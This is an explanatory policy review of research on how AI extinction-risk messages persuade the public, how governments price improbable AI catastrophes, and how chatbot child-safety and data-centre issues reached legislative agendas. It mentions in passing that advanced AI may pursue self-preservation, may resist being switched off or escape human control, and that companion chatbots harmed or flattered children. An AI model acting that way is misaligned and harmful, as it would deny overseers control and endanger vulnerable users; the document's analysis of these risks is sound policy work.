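Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed rare, and the Bletchley summit barely affected them. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news of three deaths, first that of a Belgian man, then Sewell Setzer III's, and finally Adam Raine's. The jump in August 2025, when Raine's family sued, was by far the largest. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero, rose at the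 same time.

This is the most suggestive evidence that a vivid harm can make people interested in rules, and it comes from searches people made unprompted. But searching takes little effort, and reporters covering the lawsuit were also writing about regulation, so readers may only have been following the story. The choice of search phrase also matters, because someone frightened by a film about a robot uprising is more likely to search for "will AI take over" than for "AI extinction".

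Searches for "AI extinction" also rose in August 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues dismiss this peak as a side effect of the interest in suicides. If they are right about the cause, the peak is more interesting than they suggest, because it means news of a vivid harm led some people towards the most speculative one instead of distracting them from it. However, this is a single small peak, and other news that month could have caused it.

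### Three explanations that the test left alone

Why would extinction do badly? Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers:

- People avoid thoughts of death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, so they dismiss the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves very quickly feels unrealistic to them.
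- People remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has any experience of an AI takeover.

The message test compared themes and examined none of these barriers. Each barrier would need its own experiment, such as one that presents the same AI risk to two groups but reminds only one of them of death. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that their use of the theories is inferential and that they lack direct experimental evidence for AI. They are less careful in the abstract, where they say that the message test validates the findings.

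The results fit the first barrier poorly. The children theme did very well, even though people discussing it in the focus groups kept returning to the deaths of Setzer and Raine. Weapons of mass destruction, also a reminder of death, did better than inequality, which isn't one. The theory also has problems outside AI. In 2022 Richard Klein and colleagues reported that 21 laboratories had tried to reproduce one of its central findings, that people reminded of death become more defensive about their own country, and had found no effect.

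The third barrier fits better, since jobs and children are both close to home, but so do several other explanations. People may have rejected the extinction messages because they couldn't see what a petition would do about extinction, or because they thought it was unlikely, in which case no special psychological defence is needed to explain their response.

Trippenbach and colleagues raise the good objection to their own argument that the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war destroying an American city, drew public attention to the issue. They answer that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many people remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That may be right, and it also suggests that a catastrophe can mobilise people if they can picture it, as does the imagined nerve-agent victim in *If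 trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*.

They advise campaigning on everyday harms and using the resulting pressure to win broader rules, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They accept that such a campaign could produce nothing beyond age limits for chatbots, and they have no data on which outcome is more likely.

### What a score of 14 means

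Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a larger test in March 2026, randomly assigning arguments about 11 harms from AI to 3,467 British adults. It described the results in Transcend Media Service's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*. Environmental damage was the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job loss, the harm people mention most often without prompting, ranked much lower, and extinction ranked last.

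The scores in circulation come from the same forum post that repeated the doubtful claim that concern halved in two years. The post gives environmental harms 100 on a mobilisation index, job loss 58, relationship harms 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative, with the best argument set to 100 and the others placed below it. The 14 is unlikely to mean that 14% of people would act on extinction, because the 100 would then mean that everyone would act on environmental harms.

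We can infer little from a relative score about how many people were willing to act unless we know what zero means. Suppose the environmental argument, which scores 100, made 30% of people willing to act. If zero means that nobody was willing, a score of 14 represents about 4% of people. If zero means that 20% were willing, the same score represents about 21%.

| Argument | Index | If 0 means 0% and 100 means 30% | If 0 means 20% and 100 means 30% |
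|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 | 30% | 30% |
| Job loss | 58 | 17% | 26% |
| Relationship harms | 38 | 11% | 24% |
| Extinction | 14 | 4% | 21% |

In the first case, extinction is a hopeless campaign theme. In the second, it is slightly worse than the alternatives, and a campaigner who cares most about extinction might sensibly use it anyway. The percentages are invented, but the index scores are compatible with both cases, so the ranking is safer to quote than the scores.

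By the end of the trial, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The trial has an advantage over the American message test because it recorded an action, not just an opinion about a message. But the figure covers all participants, so it doesn't show whether readers of the extinction argument signed less often. If each person read one argument, about 300 people read each, and a difference of less than about seven percentage points between two arguments could easily be due to chance.

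Social Change Lab also reports that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This fits the idea that people respond more when they can find someone to blame. However, the researchers assigned people to arguments and not to emotions, so people already inclined to protest may have been quicker to get angry.

The two tests' results on jobs differ less than they seem to, because the American test didn't include environmental messages, the theme that did best in Britain. Environmental arguments may also benefit from having an obvious target in data centres, which residents can object to at planning meetings. A Gallup poll cited by Social Change Lab found that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. A petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures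 and stopped the project. The biggest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk, drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, though joining a march takes much more time than signing a petition.

### An hour at Harvard

Participants in these tests read a few lines or a short text. Messages about extinction may need a longer argument than messages about job losses, because most people already understand why losing a job is bad and how it might happen. The closest thing to a test of a long argument is a survey from a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026.

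*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after a talk and discussion. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

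About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Respondents chose from seven probability ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each to calculate averages. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because the two figures represent adjacent ranges. Of the 89, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

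| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers' answers shifted most, as we would expect if the arguments themselves had an effect, since people who already knew the arguments had less to learn. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so the fall in that row means very little.

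The audience was not representative of the general public. People who attend an event about a book with that title are presumably interested in the subject. Their median estimate at the start was 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded development, gave a median of 5%. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

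The study also had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour with a likeable speaker and could guess what he hoped they would say. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if those who left early were unconvinced, the results are too favourable. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later or checked whether anyone had acted on what they had heard.

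The survey shows that some willing listeners will raise an already high estimate of the risk after an hour of argument. This is compatible with a one-sentence message about extinction doing worse than other one-sentence messages among people who hadn't asked to hear about it.

### Comparing the designs

| Study | What people received | Compared with | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
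| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines | No headlines | Ratings of risks |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Short messages, four at a time | Each other | Most and least compelling |
| Social Change Lab | One of 11 arguments | Other arguments | Willingness to act, and a petition |
| Kestin and Soares | An hour of talk and questions | Their own earlier answers | Estimated probability and priority |

Extinction headlines raised people's ratings of the danger in the first study, and extinction messages came last in the next two. The results can both hold because the first study measured belief and the others measured something closer to mobilisation. Changing one doesn't reliably change the other. In two experiments on persuasion by chatbots, with 14,779 participants, conversations raised the share of people signing a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers found no evidence that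 the conversations that most changed attitudes also most changed behaviour, so campaigners who want signatures should measure those directly rather than rely on attitude change.

Several of the researchers have a stake in their results. Two of the four people behind the American message test work at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI by appealing to everyday concerns, and the test's results support that strategy. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, Social Change Lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. Social Change Lab's founder previously worked with the climate movement Extinction Rebellion. Soares's survey evaluated a talk he gave himself. These stakes don't make the numbers wrong, and two organisations with different backgrounds both found that extinction ranked last, which is mildly reassuring. The result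 about distraction comes from university political scientists with no such stake.

### The public and the legislators

Some people who work on extinction risk can accept these findings without changing their approach, because they never planned to start a mass movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes their traditional approach as an "inside game" of taking jobs at AI companies, in government or at think tanks and arguing for caution from there. Their main audience is a few hundred officials and legislators.

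Some evidence suggests that extinction arguments work on legislators. A three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used them to persuade over a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to publicly support AI safety measures. A meeting with a legislator is more like the Harvard event than a message test, because there is time to explain the argument and answer objections. Legislators also have more reason than voters to listen, because they can affect the law.

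Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public mobilisation is necessary because legislators won't take on powerful companies unless the public cares. That is too strong as a general rule, since California passed SB 53 without a mass movement, but they may be right about rules that would cost AI companies much more than that fairly modest law.

A public movement could also go wrong. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht warns safety advocates that building one would summon "spirits" they cannot control. A movement formed around water use or chatbots might get what it asked for and then have no reason to continue, even if loss of control had not been addressed. Trippenbach and colleagues partly agree, since they also advise against a popular movement devoted to AI safety alone.

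The case for lobbying legislators directly has not been tested in the way that the public messages have. Parliamentarians who agreed to meet ControlAI may have been sympathetic already, and adding a name to a statement carries much less political risk than voting for a law that a minister opposes. To find out whether the extinction argument persuaded them, someone would have to brief randomly chosen legislators on extinction and the others on jobs or children, then compare what the two groups did.

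## How governments use estimates of improbable or distant AI risks

In surveys in 2022 and 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. A government economist can multiply that estimate by a number of deaths and a monetary value per death, while an emergency planner has to convert it into a chance over the next five years, which makes it look much smaller. Some critics think neither should use it.

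### The case against using the number

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor make the critics' case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They start from the principle that a government must give people a reason they can examine when it restricts their freedom. If officials stop companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download, people lose something now, and a forecaster's estimate of a 5% risk is a poor reason for that unless the forecaster can explain the estimate.

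Most risk estimates come from counting past events in a group of similar cases, called a reference class. For extinction by AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. We cannot learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the outcome depends on technical progress and on what governments do.

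Estimates of these risks rely on personal judgment and vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, with a median of 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show whose estimates of improbable risks to trust. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to tell them apart with confidence.

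This part of the argument goes too far, because an organiser could ask only about unlikely events. If a forecaster gave each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, the chance that none would happen is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If none did, that would be decent evidence that the forecaster was too pessimistic. It wouldn't show much about AI, though, since someone who is good at forecasting coups may be bad at forecasting superintelligence. The lack of comparable cases is the stronger objection.

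Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who find AI frighteningly powerful are more likely to study it. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That may be a fair way to decide who has to justify a law, but it isn't evidence about how large the risk is.

### Why experts disagree

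Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Respondents tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Academics averaged 2.93 on a five-point scale of agreement that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, while safety researchers averaged 1.29.

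The people who worried least also knew least about the ideas behind the worry. One of these is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract's claim that only 21% had heard of it must be wrong, since the other 37% knew at least a little about it.)

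Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. This might help, but people who already find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it, so their unfamiliarity with the concepts could be a result of their lack of worry rather than its cause. The tournament is also evidence against ignorance as the main cause. Its participants argued for months and were offered money for persuading others, yet few changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

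Only 10% of those invited answered Field's survey. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship programme that Field also belonged to, so the averages for that group are unreliable. But if experts really are split into two camps, a single summary figure can mislead. If half say 10% and the other half say almost zero, the average is about 5%, which neither group believes. An official might learn more by asking whether developers could switch off a misbehaving system, because tests can provide some evidence about that.

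### Doing nothing is also a bet

Officials who refuse to estimate a probability still have to decide what to do. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) compares them to someone at a crosswalk, who must choose whether to cross or wait. An official who does nothing about AI is betting that the downsides of action would outweigh the benefits.

This is right, but turning down a $10 billion programme implies only that the official values its expected benefit at less than $10 billion. It doesn't make the experts' 5% estimate any more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the numbers are poor is compatible with Phillips-Robins's view that officials will act on some number anyway.

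One alternative is the precautionary principle, which in its strict form requires officials to prevent the worst case, however unlikely. Phillips-Robins objects that this would forbid a heart drug expected to save thousands of lives if there were a 0.001% chance that the trials had missed a serious defect. The principle also gives no direction when every option has a worst case, since developing AI might destroy humanity, while forgoing it might leave people dying of diseases it could have cured.

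Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development and think such restrictions would probably increase the risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk, and suggested that policies should be helpful if the risk turns out to be high. Both points seem fair.

Another commenter argued that estimates of AI risk lack a clear baseline. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out any attempt to deflect the asteroid, which lets officials judge how much an attempt would help. AI companies, however, try to make their systems controllable anyway, if only to sell them. If officials are told only that the risk is 5%, they can't tell how much safety work the forecaster assumed. To judge a policy, they need an estimate of how much it would change the risk.

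### What a small cut in the risk is worth

Cost-benefit analysis uses that kind of estimate. It also needs a dollar value for preventing a death, which economists get from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's range for 2021 was about $7 million to $16.5 million.

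Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the method to a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They put its cost at less than $400 billion. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. At least five people in nine would die in such a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points:

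0.055% × 330 million Americans = 181,500 expected lives saved

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 = $646 billion

The last line discounts the benefit by 7% a year, treating all of it as arriving at the end of the decade. The package still passes easily, even though the calculation counts only American lives and gives no weight to whether future generations will exist. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

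The weak point in Shulman and Thornley's case is the estimate that their package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage point. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which is a modest guess but still a guess. They have a better argument for the pandemic measures because it draws on past pandemics, whereas no past AI disaster supports a similar calculation. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year.

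Officials can avoid part of this problem by starting with a policy's cost and calculating how much it would have to reduce the risk to be justified. Extinction would kill everyone, so the same method values a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction at about $1.2 trillion. The table shows how large a cut would justify each of two costs. It also shows what share of the risk that cut would be if the tournament's median estimates were right and the risk were spread evenly until 2100. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The $1 trillion figure is a hypothetical cost for a severe restriction on AI development.

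| Cost over ten years | Cut needed to break even | Share of the risk (superforecasters) | Share of the risk (AI experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.0009 points | 2% | 0.2% |
| $1 trillion | 0.085 points | More than all of it | 22% |

Even on the superforecasters' low estimate, the cheap programme is worth funding if it removes about 2% of the risk. The expensive restriction is not worth its cost on that estimate, and on the AI experts' higher estimate it is worthwhile only if it removes more than 20% of the risk. The dispute over probabilities therefore matters most for expensive policies, which are also the ones that Narayanan and Kapoor think should not be based on such estimates.

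### Circular A-4

When US agencies analyse a proposed regulation, they follow Circular A-4, guidance that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued in 2003. Phillips-Robins reported in 2022 that no public assessment of a regulation had tried to put a value on controlling misaligned or hostile AI. The Supreme Court has let agencies round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero in some circumstances. A risk rounded to zero adds nothing to an analysis's expected death toll, however many people the disaster could kill.

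Phillips-Robins proposed amending the circular so that agencies would estimate catastrophic risks numerically and also justify the policy in writing. The written justification is meant to check the calculations, partly to guard against problems like Pascal's mugging. An analyst's claim that a rule will save ten lives may well be true, but if the claim is billions, there is a good chance that the analysis contains an error. Phillips-Robins also wanted each relevant agency to submit a yearly plan for catastrophic and existential risks.

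OMB revised the circular in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to newly proposed rules from 1 March 2024 until February 2025, when OMB rescinded it and restored the 2003 version. An executive order had required the change (White House, 2025). The same order requires an agency that wants a new regulation to identify ten existing ones to eliminate.

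The reversal makes distant harms count for less. The 2023 version used a standard discount rate of 2%, while the 2003 version uses 3% and 7%. Under the 2003 version, agencies may add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations. A dollar of harm 50 years from now counts for 37 cents at 2% and 3 cents at 7%.

The 2003 circular recommends break-even calculations, like the one in the table, when an agency can't quantify a benefit, so an agency that wanted to regulate AI catastrophes could still make its case. But the circular only guides the analysis of rules that an agency has already chosen to consider, and it gives agencies no reason to consider new ones.

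### Risk registers and the next five years

Many governments also keep a register of national risks. British officials plot each risk on a grid, scoring its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. They consider accidents and natural hazards over the next five years, and malicious acts such as cyber attacks over the next two, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The lowest likelihood score covers chances below 0.2%, and the next covers 0.2% to 1%.

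If officials treat the researchers' 5% as a chance over the next century and spread it evenly, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.95^(5/100), or 0.26%, which scores 2. If they classify the catastrophe as malicious, they use two years instead, which lowers the chance to 0.10% and the score to 1.

Officials include risks on the register even if they consider them unlikely, such as a catastrophic national power outage. But they plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out "highly unlikely extremes", and experts disagree about whether human extinction from AI is one of those extremes. The impact scale also stops at 5, so human extinction could score no higher than a severe pandemic, which already scores 5.

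The grid handles rising risks badly too. A danger with no chance of happening in the next five years and a 1% chance in each year after that gets the lowest possible likelihood score today, even though it has a 22% chance of happening within 30 years. If the forecasters who expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 are right, five years may be long enough. A slow risk such as gradual disempowerment may not fit the grid at all, because the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* defines likelihood as the chance that the scenario occurs at least once in the period, and gradual disempowerment doesn't happen on a specific date.

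This isn't necessarily a fault in the register, which is meant to help people prepare for emergencies with stockpiles and response teams. A response team couldn't do much about gradual disempowerment. But it becomes a problem if ministers treat the register as a complete list of what could go badly wrong.

In July 2025 the UK government published the *Chronic risks analysis*, its first separate assessment of medium- and long-term risks. It covers 26 risks, including AI, climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Officials decided that probabilistic assessment works less well for risks like these and used literature reviews, workshops about possible futures and maps of how the risks affect each other.

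The AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks and lost jobs. It also notes that AI could help someone design a biological weapon and could concentrate more power in large technology companies. It lists two longer-term uncertainties, the effect on jobs and an AI arms race between countries, and does not include loss of control or extinction among them. One passage comes close to describing gradual disempowerment when it warns that automation could reduce income tax revenue, but it does not raise the effect on citizens' influence.

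In the main register, officials treat AI largely as something that worsens other dangers. Defence Online (2026) reports that they added seven risks in July 2026, including cyber attacks on water, data and police systems, as AI made such attacks more sophisticated and common. Officials responsible for a risk must now show at each update how chronic risks such as AI contribute to sudden emergencies. They therefore consider AI regularly, but only as a contributor to emergencies already on the register.

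Officials no longer use the 5% estimate because they give likelihood scores only to acute risks, and they classify AI as chronic. This spares them an argument about whose estimate to believe, but it leaves ministers with no common scale for comparing AI with other risks on the same list of 26, such as plant pests.

A separate British exercise also uses no probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents possible futures to help policymakers plan, with a warning that it is not a statement of policy. The five scenarios range from slow progress to a take-off with "severe risks", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Officials can check whether a policy would work in all five. But if it fails in only one, they need some idea of how likely that scenario is before they pay to fix the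 policy.

### Letting insurers set a price

Trout proposes a law requiring the few companies that build the most advanced AI to insure themselves against specified catastrophes. Insurers have no better data on AI catastrophes than governments do, but they lose money when they guess wrong. Their premiums would partly substitute for an agreed probability, since a company would pay for the risk it creates even if people still disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is.

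The law's effect would depend heavily on its details. If it required only about $100 million of cover for a wide range of AI harms, insurers would probably exclude catastrophes where they could, and wait to learn about the other risks from claims. The largest companies would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent, and little would change. Trout would ban captives for this purpose and require cover of about $2 billion or more for disasters such as attacks on infrastructure or with biological weapons.

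Insurers may not want to sell that much cover. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects premiums of 6–10% of the maximum payout for cover of a few hundred million dollars, and expects the market to fail somewhere above $500 million. The government would then have to push AI companies to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or force existing insurers to share the risk. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on what the inspectors find.

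Trout's case studies suggest that insurers do reasonably well when they know about a danger but are unsure of its probability, as with nuclear accidents. They did badly with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long COVID-19 lockdowns, which they hadn't considered. The scheme also requires that courts can determine who caused the harm. Trout accepts that liability insurance works poorly for harms that are diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace to anyone, and gradual disempowerment has all three features.

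Even for a sudden catastrophe, the premium would be a poor measure of the risk to society. An insurer with a $2 billion limit pays the same whether the disaster does $2 billion of damage or $2 trillion. A premium of 8% of the limit also doesn't mean that the insurer sees an 8% chance of disaster, because the price includes profit and a charge for uncertainty. The better argument for the insurance scheme is that it would pay someone to inspect AI companies and press them to fix any problems found.

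### Inventing disasters and pricing them

Insurers can't price disasters that nobody has thought of, so *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine for imagining more of them. An agency would write a detailed story of an AI catastrophe and send it to experienced underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers. They would estimate how likely the catastrophe is and how much damage it would do, and revise their estimates in light of real events. The agency would then combine the estimates, publish them with the story and start on the next one.

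If the underwriters estimated that a scenario had a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would cause $50 billion in damage, it would add $50 million to the expected yearly loss. In one of the paper's stories, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it through New York subway cars.

The idea comes from the US government's terrorism insurance programme, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the wind speed and the quantity of radioactive caesium. The programme asked only for losses, and it offers no precedent for the harder task of estimating how likely such an attack is.

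Carpenter and colleagues argue that the routine works best when the underwriters are independent of the writers, so that people who are good at imagining disasters don't also decide how likely those disasters are. This would help with the bias that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect among AI researchers. Carpenter and colleagues also recommend working on several kinds of catastrophe at once, and writing stories with enough causal detail to show what could have prevented the disaster.

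However, each added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written, even as it makes the story easier to picture and perhaps easier to believe. Underwriters would have to estimate the chance of any attack broadly like the one described, not the chance of a nerve-agent attack on one particular morning, and Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details underwriters should treat as essential. The underwriters would also have no track record with AI catastrophes, so their numbers would still be judgments. Officials could at least see what each number referred to and argue about one step of the story at a time.

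The process would suit a cyber attack or an engineered pandemic much better than a slow loss of human influence. Carpenter and colleagues' equation for total losses includes one term for sudden disasters and another for gradual change, but the stories underwriters receive are all about sudden disasters, so nobody in the process would estimate the gradual term.

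## How AI risks reach the political agenda

Officials can estimate a risk or insure against it only after someone decides that it deserves official attention. Since at least the 1970s, political scientists have studied how problems reach the political agenda, and their theories differ on whether a slow risk can reach it without a disaster. As of late 2026, AI provides three test cases for these theories: chatbots that harm children, data centres, and catastrophes that have not happened.

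### Four accounts of agenda-setting

The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in a 1972 article on the environment. At first only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that the government can solve it. Their enthusiasm fades as they learn how much a solution would cost, and their attention moves to a newer issue. But agencies and programmes created during the enthusiastic stage often survive.

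Attention to extinction from AI in 2023 roughly followed Anthony Downs's "issue-attention cycle", in which public interest in a problem surges and then fades, but institutions created during the surge often survive. Google searches for the topic peaked that May and soon fell, but the AI Safety Institute that the British government founded in November, now called the AI Security Institute, still tests new models. If Downs is right, people who worry about a slow risk should use a short burst of attention to set up permanent institutions.

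In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently: problems that people have noticed, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A proposal has its best chance when someone joins all three during a short "policy window". A disaster can open the window, but so can a new governor or an alarming statistic. A slow risk can therefore reach the agenda without a disaster if its advocates have a bill ready. Gradual disempowerment is at a disadvantage because nobody yet has a plan to put in such a bill.

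In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones try to explain why policy barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. They argue that a small group of officials and companies can control a policy area as long as outsiders accept a favourable image of it. Critics break that control by changing the image and by taking the dispute to another venue, such as a court or a state legislature, where they have more allies. News coverage of American nuclear power, for example, had turned negative years before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. On this theory, governments will ignore a slow risk for too long and then respond abruptly, which can still work for a polluted river but not for a risk that ends in extinction.

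Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare event that harms a particular place or group and that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. Birkland found that an event's effect depends on who is ready to use it. After earthquakes, engineers and seismologists came to Congress with proposals for reducing damage from future ones. Hurricanes had no comparable group of experts, and Congress talked mostly about relief.

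*Where is the AI safety movement?*, published in Waging Nonviolence by researchers at Social Change Lab, similarly argues that trigger events mostly amplify movements that already exist. There is already a movement around loss of control, with experts and draft laws, so a serious incident could have a large effect. Few people are ready to use an event to draw attention to gradual disempowerment, which may never produce an event that meets Birkland's definition.

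### Votes for relief but not for prevention

Even officials who understand a danger may gain little by preventing it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but not where it had spent more on preparedness.

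Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Yet the government spent an average of about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

The $15 estimate is less certain than the finding about votes, because counties that get preparedness money may differ from other counties in ways that also affect their losses. Voters may also have been unaware of the preparedness spending rather than ungrateful for it, since a family notices a relief cheque but probably never hears about a better flood plan.

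Applied to AI, the finding suggests that a legislator will get more credit for helping a bereaved family than for preventing a catastrophe nobody sees. Several states have still passed laws on catastrophic risk, which would be unlikely if only votes mattered.

### Chatbots and children

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, eight months after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died. State senator Steve Padilla introduced California's SB 243 in January 2025. Adam Raine died after that, so his death cannot have prompted the bill, although it may have helped it pass. Padilla told Tulfo and Liu (2026), in *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*, that the issue hit especially close to home after Raine's death.

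Garcia and Matthew Raine both testified to the Senate in September 2025. A month later, California had its law, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the GUARD Act, which would make chatbot companies verify users' ages and would ban companion chatbots for minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026 (Nhando, 2026, *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*). By June the full Senate had not scheduled a vote. In August a Senate committee approved four more child-safety proposals, some of them on chatbots. The House had already passed a rival package that several senators called "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

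Congress had not enacted a chatbot law more than a year after the hearing, even though the harm was vivid, the witnesses were sympathetic and both parties were supportive. States moved much faster. Tulfo and Liu report that legislators in 49 states and the District of Columbia introduced 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care between the start of 2025 and June 2026, and that more than half of those states enacted at least one.

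The newer laws also go further than SB 243, which mostly requires warnings and a plan for users in crisis. In September 2026, California added a duty to assess each chatbot's risks to children and submit to an independent audit, according to the Associated Press. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the same set of bills limits chatbot sessions. New York's October law bans companion chatbots from flattering children or offering them personal opinions. *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (The Indian Express, 2026) notes that the law doesn't define flattery, so a company may struggle to tell whether its chatbot can praise a child's homework.

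Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, calls such bills a "legislative reflex" and warns of moral panic. Ambrose writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help to fund. "Reflex" describes California's audits poorly, but Ambrose's complaint that many bills copy age checks and bans from earlier fights over social media is more persuasive. As Kingdon would expect, child-safety campaigners attached solutions they already had to a new problem, the chatbot deaths.

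### Data centres

Opposition to data centres grew without any single disaster. Residents objected to one building at a time, usually because of water, noise or electricity bills. More than 500 local jurisdictions had approved moratoriums or bans before the midterms, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). On 3 November, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres. (Truthout counts 13 states with such measures, while Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, counts ten.)

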